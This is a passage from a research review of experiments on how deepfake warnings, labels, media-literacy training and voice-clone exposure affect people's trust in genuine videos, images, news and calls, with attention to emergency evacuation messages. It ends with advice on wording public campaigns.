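Unlike the other teams, Clark and Lewandowsky asked how far people rely on a video after a warning, as well as whether they think it is fake. In the second of their three experiments, in April 2023, 275 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local government official, and then watched a one-minute clip, supposedly filmed in secret in a bar, in which he admits to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others saw a deepfake of it with another man's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

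Before the clip, some viewers read a general warning: "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos." Others read a label saying that the video they were about to see was a deepfake, even when it was real. A third group read neither. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, on scales from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes").

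The general warning made people trust the real video confession less, but it didn't make them more likely to call it a deepfake. The average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49, roughly from "probably yes" to halfway between "probably" and "maybe". The deepfake rating also fell, from 0.33 to −0.18, but that small change could be due to chance.

The two groups compared here had 39 people each, so the estimate is imprecise: the effect on guilt ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05 standard deviations, or from trivial to very large. Clark and Lewandowsky made ten planned comparisons in this experiment but did not apply a stricter standard to each, reasoning that each tested a separate preregistered hypothesis. Chance alone would produce a difference in guilt ratings this large about 1 time in 100, which would not pass the strictest correction for ten tests. The result is still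 believable, partly because the same warning cut guilt ratings for the deepfake much more clearly, from 2.14 to 0.73.

Clark and Lewandowsky's small sample does not explain why their results conflict with the American political experiments. Ternovski and colleagues found that a general warning raised the belief that a real video was fake by about 0.5 standard deviations for the fictional politician and 0.2 for Romney. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are compatible with a rise of at most 0.07 standard deviations. If their warning had worked as the earlier one did, their results would probably have been different even with a group of 39.

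The two warnings differed in tone. The 2020 version told people that scientists were worried, while the 2023 version mainly asked them to be aware, though both explained that deepfakes were becoming easier to make. The clips also differed. A Republican defending abortion rights or a politician recommending essential oils for cancer gives viewers a reason to suspect a fake, but a story about a corrupt local official is ordinary. Nobody has varied the tone and the clips separately, so either could explain the different results.

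The table sets out what each experiment asked people about genuine material and how a general warning changed their answers.

| Experiment | Genuine material | What people judged | Change after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues, fictional politician | Filmed speech | Is the video faked? | Up 0.73 points on a 7-point scale |
| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | Debate clip | Is the video faked? | Up 0.26 points |
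| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | Debate clip | Did he ever support access to abortion? | 14.1 percentage points fewer said "true" |
| Tulin and colleagues | Headlines with pictures (and false ones) | Did the event happen? | Slightly more said "no" |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Filmed confession | Is the video faked? | No clear change |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Filmed confession | Is the man guilty? | Down 0.69 points on a 7-point scale |

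The experiments produced conflicting results only when people judged whether the video was faked. When people judged the content of the message, such as what Romney supported or whether Carter took a bribe, those who had been warned gave genuine material less weight each time, although the effect was small and uncertain in Canada.

In an emergency, whether people believe and act on a message matters more than whether they call it a deepfake. A woman who sees a video of the county sheriff telling everyone in her valley to leave might tell a researcher that it was probably not a deepfake, but still treat the order as one hint among several and wait for a second before packing the car. A survey that counted only "fake" answers would record no harm from deepfake warnings in her case. Such a survey could also overstate the harm, because someone who has just read a warning may tick "fake" when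 the survey seems to invite it, but would still leave if the sheriff told them to.

People can rely less on a genuine video without changing their verdict. Clark and Lewandowsky asked people to explain their answers, and 35 of the 39 unwarned viewers of the real video judged Carter guilty because of what they had watched, compared with 32 of the 39 who read the general warning. Most of the fall in the average rating therefore came from people who still thought him guilty but were less sure. Whether this loss of confidence matters depends on how sure people need to be before they act.

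Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that officials and platforms should avoid general warnings altogether. In their data, however, the general warning reduced reliance on the deepfake by 1.41 points, about twice as much as on the real video. This difference favours warnings, but it could be due to chance. If it is real, and 50 of every 1,000 videos people see are fake, as in the earlier invented example, the total loss of reliance would be about nine times as large for the 950 genuine videos as for the 50 fakes. Their advice makes sense where fakes are rare, but one experiment with groups of this size is weak evidence for abandoning general warnings everywhere, including where fakes are common.

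Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the wider research in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, writing that general warnings help people little or not at all in spotting deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content. This is not an independent opinion, because Clark and Lewandowsky are among the co-authors. The paper's two new experiments used labels on fakes and included no genuine video.

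Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge a problem with the story of John Carter, who is fictional. Viewers had to imagine a fictional world and then decide what counted as evidence inside it. Some may have judged him like a film character, whose confession the audience accepts whether or not the footage is "real". Participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but the researchers can't rule it out.

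### Doubt that starts with fakes or with flaws

People can also learn that video can deceive by watching AI-generated clips, without being given a warning. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of watching such clips in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. Some of the 100 participants first watched AI-generated clips, openly disclosed as such, while the others first watched clips made by people. Everyone then watched clips made by people. Those who had started with the AI clips reported more doubt about whether the later, genuine clips were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgments, even though the AI clips had been disclosed. These results are self-reported, however, and the suspicion people report can differ from how they act.

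Suspicion may also change what people look at. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half real and half AI-made, of scenes such as a match going into water. Participants first watched 20 clips and described what happened, then watched 20 others and judged which were AI-made. In the second task, their eyes made larger jumps across the AI-made clips and rested for less time on each spot. In one AI-made clip, a flame bursts a balloon while a stick in the background turns into two. People describing the clip mostly watched the balloon, while people checking for AI spread their attention and looked more at the faulty stick.

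A person who studies a sheriff's video for faults in the same way might miss which road is closed. But Shi and colleagues told people to look for AI, a much stronger prompt than a warning heard months before. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. People judged only 66 percent of the clips correctly and mistook roughly a third of the real ones for AI.

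Warned viewers sometimes find faults that aren't there. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. When the researchers asked participants to pick the deepfake out of five videos, 21.6 percent succeeded, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

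Genuine video can have faults too. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used a recorded lesson about viruses to test how poor quality affects credibility. In the first of three experiments, 333 Americans watched the lesson either untouched or with a semi-transparent copy of the picture drifting over the original. The words and sound were the same, but average credibility on a seven-point scale was 5.8 for the altered version and 6.2 for the untouched one.

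The second experiment, with 355 people, gave a less clear result. Viewers rated the lesson less credible when the picture was poor or the sound lagged a second behind the lips than when the voice only had an echo. But none of these versions differed reliably from the untouched lesson, and the echo alone did not lower credibility at all. In the third experiment, a version with a synthetic face and voice scored 5.64, compared with 6.18 for the original recording.

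Wegmann and colleagues gave participants no warning and asked them at the end whether the video had been digitally altered. In each of the three experiments, between 10 and 14 percent of the people who had watched the untouched recording said yes, and around 40 percent didn't know. People who believed a video was altered tended to find it less credible, whether or not they were right. These results give an idea of how much doubt an ordinary recording can attract when people are asked whether it was altered.

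The effect of a poor picture matters in emergencies because a mayor who records a message on a phone in the rain, over a weak connection, will produce worse video than a criminal with a good AI model. Credibility fell only modestly in these experiments, however, and even the blurred lesson scored close to 6 out of 7. Viewers of the distorted versions also learned as much as viewers of the original, so the poorer picture did not stop them from taking in what was said.

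Fakes can also damage trust in whoever sends the genuine messages. *False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from June 2023 in which some participants saw an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge, styled as a social media post, and a control group saw nothing. The bridge was in Detroit for the 303 Americans and in the west of Singapore for the 310 Singaporeans. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5. Among Americans, average distrust was 3.19 in the control group and 3.48 among those who saw the picture. In Singapore there was no real difference (2.51 in the control group and 2.46 among those who saw the picture).

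Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Singaporeans already trusted their government more, know their small country well and rarely see infrastructure fail, so they may have recognised the picture as false. The American result is modest, chance would produce one like it about 4 times in 100, and a single question is a crude measure of trust. More importantly, the result probably has little to do with doubt about fakes. The researchers didn't ask whether people believed the picture, but anyone who did would have had an ordinary reason to blame the government, and a genuine photograph of a fallen bridge might have had the same effect. The experiment suggests that people who believe a fake could trust the authorities less before any alert arrives, but it doesn't test whether they would then ignore one.

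*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries. It found that deepfakes heighten people's emotions, and that media literacy, the skill of judging media critically, was associated with finding deepfakes less credible and being less willing to share them. But the analysis covered responses to deepfakes and not to genuine messages, so it can't show whether people were better at telling real from fake or just more suspicious in general. The experiments in such analyses also vary in quality. The scoping review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* covered 22 papers on the effects of watching deepfakes and found that many didn't compare deepfakes with another kind of falsehood, such as a false text.

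### What nobody measured

None of these experiments measured whether people acted on what they were shown. UT San Antonio's *Feeling more and believing less* reports that Kang has called for research on voting, activism and financial decisions, not just people's stated willingness to share a video. Researchers should also study evacuation.

The experiments measured whether people rated videos or news as genuine, but not how they would use that judgment to decide what to do, so the ratings alone don't show whether warnings change behavior. By the earlier calculation, a person with little to lose by leaving should go even if she thinks an evacuation video is probably fake, so a warning could shift her rating by several points without changing what she does. If she instead ignores anything she thinks is probably fake, a much smaller shift could keep her at home.

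Another gap is that all three teams measured belief only in the same session as the warning. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which the harm from watching fabricated clips had largely passed by the end of a week. The effect of a warning could fade in the same way, or something in a later message could bring the warning back to mind, as truth-default theory would predict.

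The genuine material was also unlike an emergency alert, since none of it told people what to do or came from an official source such as a fire service. An official channel might protect a message from the doubt that a general warning creates, but a video that a friend shares on social media would have less protection.

These experiments were too small to detect some effects that would matter. Suppose 80 of every 100 residents would obey an evacuation order, and a deepfake warning cuts this to 76, a change about as large as the one Tulin and colleagues found in belief. In a town of 10,000 people, 400 more would stay behind. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need roughly 1,700 people in each group, all deciding whether to leave. Clark and Lewandowsky had 39 in each group, and their participants decided only whether a fictional man was guilty.

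## Experiments on warning people without losing their trust in true messages

General warnings don't tell people how to spot a fake or what they can still trust. If that is why warned people rely less on genuine material, a warning that includes this information might not have that effect. Researchers have tried teaching people what to look for, telling them that a particular set of clips contains a fake, labelling individual items, and encouraging trust in reliable sources. These experiments measured belief in images, news and video, but none asked people to act on a message.

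### Teaching people what to look for

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on about 1,100 Americans. One group read tips on common errors in fake images, such as merged fingers or shadows that fall the wrong way. The other groups either read the same tips beside example pictures, hunted for the errors in a timed game, practised on ten images with feedback, or read a paragraph on how AI makes pictures. A control group had no lesson. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

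People who saw the illustrated tips caught 74 percent of the fakes, compared with 69 percent for those who read the written tips and 61 percent for the control group. The other three lessons made no clear difference. But people who saw the illustrated tips also accepted fewer of the real images, 80 percent compared with 84 percent in the control group.

Geissler and colleagues' test does not support their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. They checked whether each trained group came within five percentage points of the control group, and the result was inconclusive every time. For the illustrated tips, the true effect could plausibly range from a gain of one point to a loss of nine. They then repeated the experiment with 561 people.

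| Lesson | Real images accepted, main sample | Fakes caught, main sample | Real images accepted, repeat | Fakes caught, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 61.3% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Written tips | 83.0% | 68.8% | 77.7% | 79.8% |
| Illustrated tips | 80.0% | 74.3% | 83.1% | 81.1% |
| Game | 81.4% | 65.7% | 74.8% | 77.7% |

In the repeat, the illustrated tips did not visibly reduce acceptance of real images, but acceptance was nearly six points lower after the written tips and more than eight points lower after the game. Only the drop after the game was statistically significant. Calculated from the averages, d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, was 1.45 for the control group, 1.84 for the illustrated tips and 1.43 for the game. The game made players more likely to answer "fake" without making them better at telling real images from fake ones.

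In the earlier mix of 950 genuine items and 50 fakes, the main sample's results imply that illustrated tips would stop people from accepting about 6 fakes but make them reject 38 more genuine items. In the repeat, the tips would also stop about 6 fakes but make people reject only 2 more genuine items. The tips would be worth using for emergency messages if the repeat is right but not if the main sample is, and the samples are too small to show which.

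In the main sample, acceptance of real images was 84 percent among people who read the paragraph on how AI makes pictures, the same as among people given no lesson. This is mild evidence against the possibility, raised by Tulin and colleagues' results, that just learning what AI can do makes people doubt genuine items.

Some of the tips would mislead people in a disaster because they also fit genuine photographs, such as one of a burst dam. One tip was that fake images may show scenes "unlikely to be seen in the real world", and another was that they can look like "a scene from a movie".

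The benefit also faded. After two weeks, any remaining gains in the main sample could have been due to chance, and in the repeat experiment only the illustrated tips still helped.

Tips have raised doubt about true items in other subjects too. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that American adults became more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. Another approach is to teach people to look beyond the item by checking its source or searching for the claim, so that they at least reach a second source and aren't just left in doubt. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested this on 2,666 German adults and found small gains in telling trustworthy from untrustworthy material, some of which could be due to chance.

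### The dispute over inoculation

Inoculation means showing people the tricks of misinformation in advance, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players gain followers by spreading misinformation, using tricks such as emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. In early tests, people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing.

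In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, to see how the games affected people's judgements of true headlines. For each point on the rating scale, they compared the share of true headlines people accepted with the share of false headlines they accepted, and plotted the results as a curve. The area under this curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. The usual method, comparing average ratings, is less reliable, because Higham has shown that it can suggest people have become better at telling true headlines from false ones when they haven't.

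When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. They just called more headlines of both kinds false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar result from an independent test on Canadian students.

One study stood out because its 1,002 Indian participants became clearly better at telling true headlines from false after playing the Bad News game. But they all judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* with 150 people of Indian nationality, and gave about half of them the sets in reverse order. Participants' ability to tell true headlines from false did not change, and neither did their general tendency to call headlines true or false.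 Each set contained only two true headlines, so this is a crude measure of trust in true news.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with larger pools of data. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of true information by 0.20. Seabrooke and colleagues respond that many of these studies did not test games, and that those that did mostly show true news losing credibility.

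*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. According to Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, it found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable information from misinformation, without adding response bias, a general tendency to judge items as true or as false.

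Both sides now count true items as well as false ones, so they disagree mostly about what the evidence shows, not how to measure it. Neither side is neutral, since Sander van der Linden co-wrote both the first evaluation of Bad News and the 2026 analysis, and Higham has co-written several papers criticising the game. The larger pool is good evidence that inoculation can improve judgement, but individual studies differ so much that campaigns cannot assume a particular game will leave trust in true messages intact.

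Practice may reduce the harm. Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, added exercises in which players learned whether their answers were right. In one of their experiments, people who only played the game shifted towards answering "false" by 0.35 standard deviations, while people who also did the exercises shifted by 0.16. Discrimination between true and false items improved by only 0.06. This fits one of the reasons Seabrooke and colleagues suggest for the game's poor results, that it trains people on fakes and gives them little practice at recognising true news.

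The game teaches players to treat emotional language as a sign of manipulation. Evacuation orders are supposed to alarm people, so players who learn this lesson could doubt a genuine order because it is alarming. None of these experiments tested this.

### Telling people that a fake is present

A general warning leaves people to guess how common fakes are. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific warning in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, the British experiment that Hedrih described. It had 1,093 participants and used a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. The researchers told one group of 365 people what deepfakes are and that at least one of the next five clips was a deepfake. After watching, they said which clips they thought were fake.

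The 21.6 percent who succeeded chose only the deepfake. Another 45 percent chose more than one clip, and the rest chose a single genuine clip. So about 78 percent of people wrongly called at least one genuine clip a fake.

Hedrih's comparison with guessing understates how well people did, because it only fits those who chose one clip, and 39 percent of them chose the right one. People had some ability to tell the clips apart, but not nearly enough to rule out the genuine ones.

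The experiment can't show how much of this suspicion the warning caused, because Lewis and colleagues asked the unwarned groups only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. The words "at least one" may also have encouraged people to choose several. Lewis and colleagues reasonably call the evidence of wider scepticism suggestive.

The unwarned groups provide weaker evidence. In these groups, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but no better at noticing when a deepfake was there. Their knowledge may not have caused the suspicion, since wary people may read more about deepfakes.

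Lewis and colleagues also show mathematically why suspicion is so often wrong. Let s be the share of items that are fake, f the share of fakes that people catch, and g the share of genuine items that they accept. When someone calls an item fake, the chance that it really is fake is

s × f / [s × f + (1 − s) × (1 − g)]

Suppose people correctly judge 65 percent of real clips and 65 percent of fakes, about what some other researchers have found for deepfake videos. If one clip in five is fake, as in this experiment, only 32 percent of the clips people call fake really are. If one in 20 is fake, the figure drops to 9 percent. A warning can therefore be accurate and still leave people wrong about most of the clips they reject. Telling people how common fakes are in a given channel might help them decide how much to trust their own suspicion.

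### Labels on single items

A label applies to one item, so it should do less damage to trust in other items. *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* (Lubag, 2024) describes an experiment in which Toni van der Meer, Michael Hameleers and Jakob Ohme compared the effects of several messages on 1,305 Americans. People who saw either misinformation or warnings about it rated accurate news as less credible. Fact-checks, which judge a particular claim, did not have this effect.

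People can later remember a genuine video as fake even when it was correctly labelled. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, 204 participants, most of them young adults, watched about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each correctly labelled as an actual video or a deepfake. Later they remembered 94 percent of the fake clips correctly but only 84 percent of the genuine ones, and misremembered the rest of the genuine clips as fake. The study had no unlabelled group for comparison, and some of the invented statements were outlandish, which must have made the fakes easier to remember.

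Labels also don't fully undo a fake's effect. Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, using a deepfake of a woman who says she saw a local politician drive away from a crash. A notice that the video was probably a deepfake made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Attacking her reputation reduced the video's influence, but it didn't make the label work better. Together, the label and the attack removed only about half of the effect the deepfake had on people who saw no label and believed she was a doctor. Viewers who saw the label also rated the voiceover as less reliable. But the voiceover was part of the flagged video and was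 also AI-generated, so this isn't clear evidence that doubt spread to genuine material.

Discrediting the person in the video would be a mistake in an emergency. A fake evacuation message would probably show the sheriff or the mayor, whose genuine messages residents need to believe. Spearing and colleagues make a similar point about public figures in general.

Labeling something as AI-made is different from labeling it as false. In an experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated eight science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social media site Weibo. Four were accurate and four were misleading. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that they appeared to be AI-generated. The notice was always true, but it lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of misleading ones.

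The researchers, who had expected the opposite result, guess that people associate machines with objectivity, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also think machines lack the expertise and warmth of a human explainer. They point out that most earlier research found that AI labels lowered ratings overall, so the boost for false posts may be specific to China or to these posts. The loss for accurate posts is more worrying for emergency managers who use AI to draft alerts, because adding a notice about AI may lose them some trust without helping anyone decide whether the alert is correct.

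### Raising trust in reliable sources

A campaign can also teach people what to believe. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged scepticism of false news, trust in reliable news, or both. All three versions helped people tell true news from false. The trust tips also made people accept and share more true news and raised their trust in traditional media.

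Altay and colleagues also varied the share of news that was true. The sceptical tips and the trust tips each worked best when half of it was true, and the mixed tips worked best when 75 percent was. Seventy-five percent is the most realistic proportion they tried, though the share of broadcast alerts that are genuine is surely higher.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation, then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

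Hoes and colleagues write in their summary that all the interventions harmed the credibility of factual information, but their detailed results are more mixed. Four of the six versions lowered belief in true statements in the United States, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and four did so in Poland, by 0.13 to 0.16. In Hong Kong none had a clear effect. Plain tips on spotting fake news were the only version that did not clearly lower belief in true statements in either the United States or Poland. They reduced belief in false statements in the United States, though not clearly in Poland.

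These losses are small. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, both the losses and the benefits were gone a week later.

One version of the news coverage tried to put the threat in proportion by adding that misinformation is less widespread than people think. It lowered belief in true statements as much as coverage without that context. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the point of what they read, so a blunter message might have done better. *Striking the balance between fake and real* compared ordinary warnings with ones that stressed how much honest information there is. It found no overall improvement in telling true from false, and under some conditions the warnings lowered ratings of accurate information. The effects depended on how much people trusted the media beforehand.

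Emma Hoes co-wrote both the encouraging and the discouraging paper, so the difference in their results can't be due to rival research teams. The trust tips may have worked because they gave people a way to recognise reliable news, whereas telling people that fakes are rare doesn't help them judge a particular item. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly on the same people, so this is only a plausible explanation.

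### Wording a public campaign

These experiments tested news, pictures and video, so anyone writing a campaign about emergency messages has to extrapolate from them. They suggest that how much a warning reduces trust in genuine messages depends partly on how the warning is given, and that no method reliably prevents this loss of trust.

The safest inference is that a campaign should describe genuine messages as well as fake ones. Compare two invented notices:

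- "Anything you see or hear could now be fake. Don't trust it until you have checked."
- "Criminals are sending texts in the county's name that ask for payment. Evacuation orders never ask for money, and every order is on the county's website. If you get one, start packing while you check."

The first notice raises doubt about every message without helping people judge any of them. The second identifies the fake, tells people how to recognise a real order, and tells them to prepare while they check, so the delay does less harm. A criminal could copy the look of a real order and leave out the request for money, so the website matters more than the description, and the notice should give its address.

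Campaigns should not teach people that urgent language or unlikely events are signs of a fake, since real emergencies have both. Training materials should include genuine alerts and give people feedback on their answers. The illustrated tips, such as pictures of merged fingers, helped people judge images better than written tips did, but there is no reason to assume they would help with text messages.

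Most of the effects faded within a week or two, so a single campaign in spring would probably do little good or harm by autumn. A county could repeat the campaign before each storm season, but the effects of repetition are harder to judge. Geissler and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people who were repeatedly trained on fake faces became more likely to call any face fake, possibly because the training showed no real ones.

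A county could test the wording of a deepfake notice before using it. It would show the notice to one group and not to another, then give both groups a set of messages that are mostly genuine, as in real life. The county should count how many genuine evacuation orders people reject and measure how long they wait before saying they would leave. It should drop any notice that leads people to reject more fakes only by making them doubt every message.

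## Experiments with voices, phone calls and scam warnings

Deepfake warnings are most personal when they concern phone calls. Police forces and banks warn parents that a caller who sounds exactly like their daughter, crying and asking for money, may be a criminal using a clone of her voice. A call also gives people less to judge by than a text or a video. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for checking callers' identities, describes someone who gets a call from her bank's fraud team and can judge it only by the caller's voice and grasp of the script. Australia requires phone companies to mark texts from unregistered sender names as "Unverified", but has no equivalent for calls.

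Someone who answers a call may wonder whether the voice is synthetic, whether it belongs to the person it sounds like, and whether to do what the caller asks. Knowing whether the voice is synthetic doesn't settle whether the call is genuine, because a human criminal can read out a fraudulent script and a real bank can use a synthetic voice for a genuine alert. In most listening experiments, participants judge only whether a voice is human or AI, so the results are indirect evidence about trust in genuine calls.

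### How often people take real voices for AI

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips to 22 Americans. The clips used four scripts typical of phone scams, such as a bank security alert and a lottery win. Men hired online recorded half of the clips, and a commercial speech generator produced the other half. Listeners labelled each clip "AI", "human" or "unsure".

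Listeners got 37.5 percent right. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" answer as a mistake. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 37.5 percent on average. Discrimination (d′) was close to zero, so the listeners were probably guessing.

"AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human recordings, although more than half of the listeners chose it for only three. The published answers imply that listeners called the human recordings AI between 40 and 49 percent of the time. They said that pauses, breathing and "um" suggested a human, and that smooth, clear or monotonous speech suggested a machine. An official calmly reading a prepared evacuation order would sound much like the voices they judged to be AI.

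This experiment can't show that people reject genuine calls, because every clip was a scam. A listener who mistook a human fraudster for a machine would still have been right to hang up. The researchers also didn't vary whether people heard a warning. They used only two human speakers, who may have sounded stilted because they were reading scripts with the hesitations written in.

Larger studies also find that people often doubt real voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial tool and played a mix of real and cloned clips to 300 listeners. Listeners correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones. In the earlier mix of 950 genuine items and 50 fakes, listeners this accurate would mistake about 310 genuine voices for AI and accept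 about 20 of the fakes. People would surely doubt fewer genuine voices in daily life, because nobody asks them to classify each caller.

Hearing convincing fakes alongside real voices can also make people doubt the real ones, even without a stronger warning. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 human voices to 50 British listeners, mixed with AI voices that copied nobody in particular. Listeners called the human voices human 81 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent among another 50 people, who heard the same human recordings on the same day but mixed with clones of those speakers. Lavan and colleagues suggest that the convincing clones made people second-guess themselves. A third group, who heard all the voices together, called the human voices human 72 percent of the time.

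This makes it hard to interpret the only comparison over time. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real or fake, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. They conclude that people are no worse at hearing signs of synthesis but increasingly distrust real speech.

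| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices called AI | AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatti and colleagues, scam scripts | 22 | 40–49% | 43–53% |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 33% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 50 | 19% | 41% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 38% | 58% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 472 | 27% | 27% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | 36% | 29% |

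Signal detection theory leads to a different interpretation of the two games. Calculated from the overall percentages, d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92, so players had become worse at telling real voices from fake ones. Their response bias also moved from almost neutral (c = 0.00) to a slight lean towards "fake" (c = 0.10). Weaker discrimination alone would have cut accuracy on real voices by about 5 points, so a greater readiness to say "fake" accounts for the other 3 or 4 points of the 8.6-point drop.

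Even that remainder may not reflect a change in public attitudes. The newer game used 138 speech systems instead of 13 and took its real clips from other collections, and its players were volunteers who found it online. Lavan and colleagues shifted judgments of the same human recordings by 19 points in one day by changing only the fakes. Müller and Choong recommend that awareness campaigns address excessive suspicion as well as fakes. This is sensible whatever caused the fall, since players rejected more than a third of the real voices.

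### Recognising a particular person

A parent who answers a frightening call cares more about whether the caller is her daughter than about whether the voice is AI-generated. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. The speakers were American public figures. Listeners said "same" in only 69 percent of their answers when both recordings were real and came from the same person on different occasions. They said it in 59 percent when one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, and in 26 percent when the recordings came from two different people of similar background, age and gender.

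So listeners mistook one real person for two nearly a third of the time. Recording the clips on different occasions seems to matter, because listeners correctly matched 91 percent of pairs when both clips came from a single recording. Barrington and colleagues found fewer such mistakes in a similar test with 304 people. The typical listener judged every real pair from the same speaker to be one person, and did the same for 83 percent of the pairs that included a clone. The speakers in that test had recorded all their clips through the same web application, often reading single sentences aloud, which probably made the clips easier to match.

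A daughter calling from the roadside after a crash won't sound the way she usually does, so her mother could doubt her for the same reason. But the mistakes people made in Tang and Groh's experiment exaggerate this risk. Listeners could not name the speaker in 78 percent of trials, and earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people make fewer of these mistakes with voices they know.

Knowing the voice doesn't reliably protect people from clones, however. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier listening studies, including one in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37 percent of the time. A voice is therefore weak evidence of who is calling, because a familiar one may be a clone and a frightened relative may sound odd.

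### Warnings and practice with voices

For voices, the closest equivalent of the political video experiments is a small study, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), in which 47 people marked the parts of recordings that sounded synthetic. The recordings were authentic, fully synthetic or a mixture of the two. The researchers varied the instructions, the listeners' mood and the labels showing where a recording came from. None of these had an overall effect on how well people detected synthetic speech. With so few listeners, though, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Tulin and colleagues found with headlines. The instructions also came just before the task, as the warnings did in the video experiments.

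Listening practice alone does little to help people tell human voices from AI ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers judged whether sentences were human or AI speech before and after hearing 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI". Their sensitivity to human speech (d′) rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but chance could explain a difference that small. Their response bias changed clearly, which the researchers interpret as a greater readiness to answer "AI". Two-thirds of the training clips were AI, so participants may have learned to expect more AI voices. A public campaign that plays mostly fake calls could have the same effect.

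Feedback may work better. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the right answer after each clip, players were 67 percent accurate in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds reached 71 percent. Part of that gain may be due to weaker players giving up earlier. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment with English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73 percent of the fakes. Hearing examples first improved this only slightly, by less than the gain in the game.

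### Training against scams and phishing

Fraud training is older than deepfake warnings and raises the same problem, since someone who learns to delete every email that appears to come from her bank will miss the real ones too.

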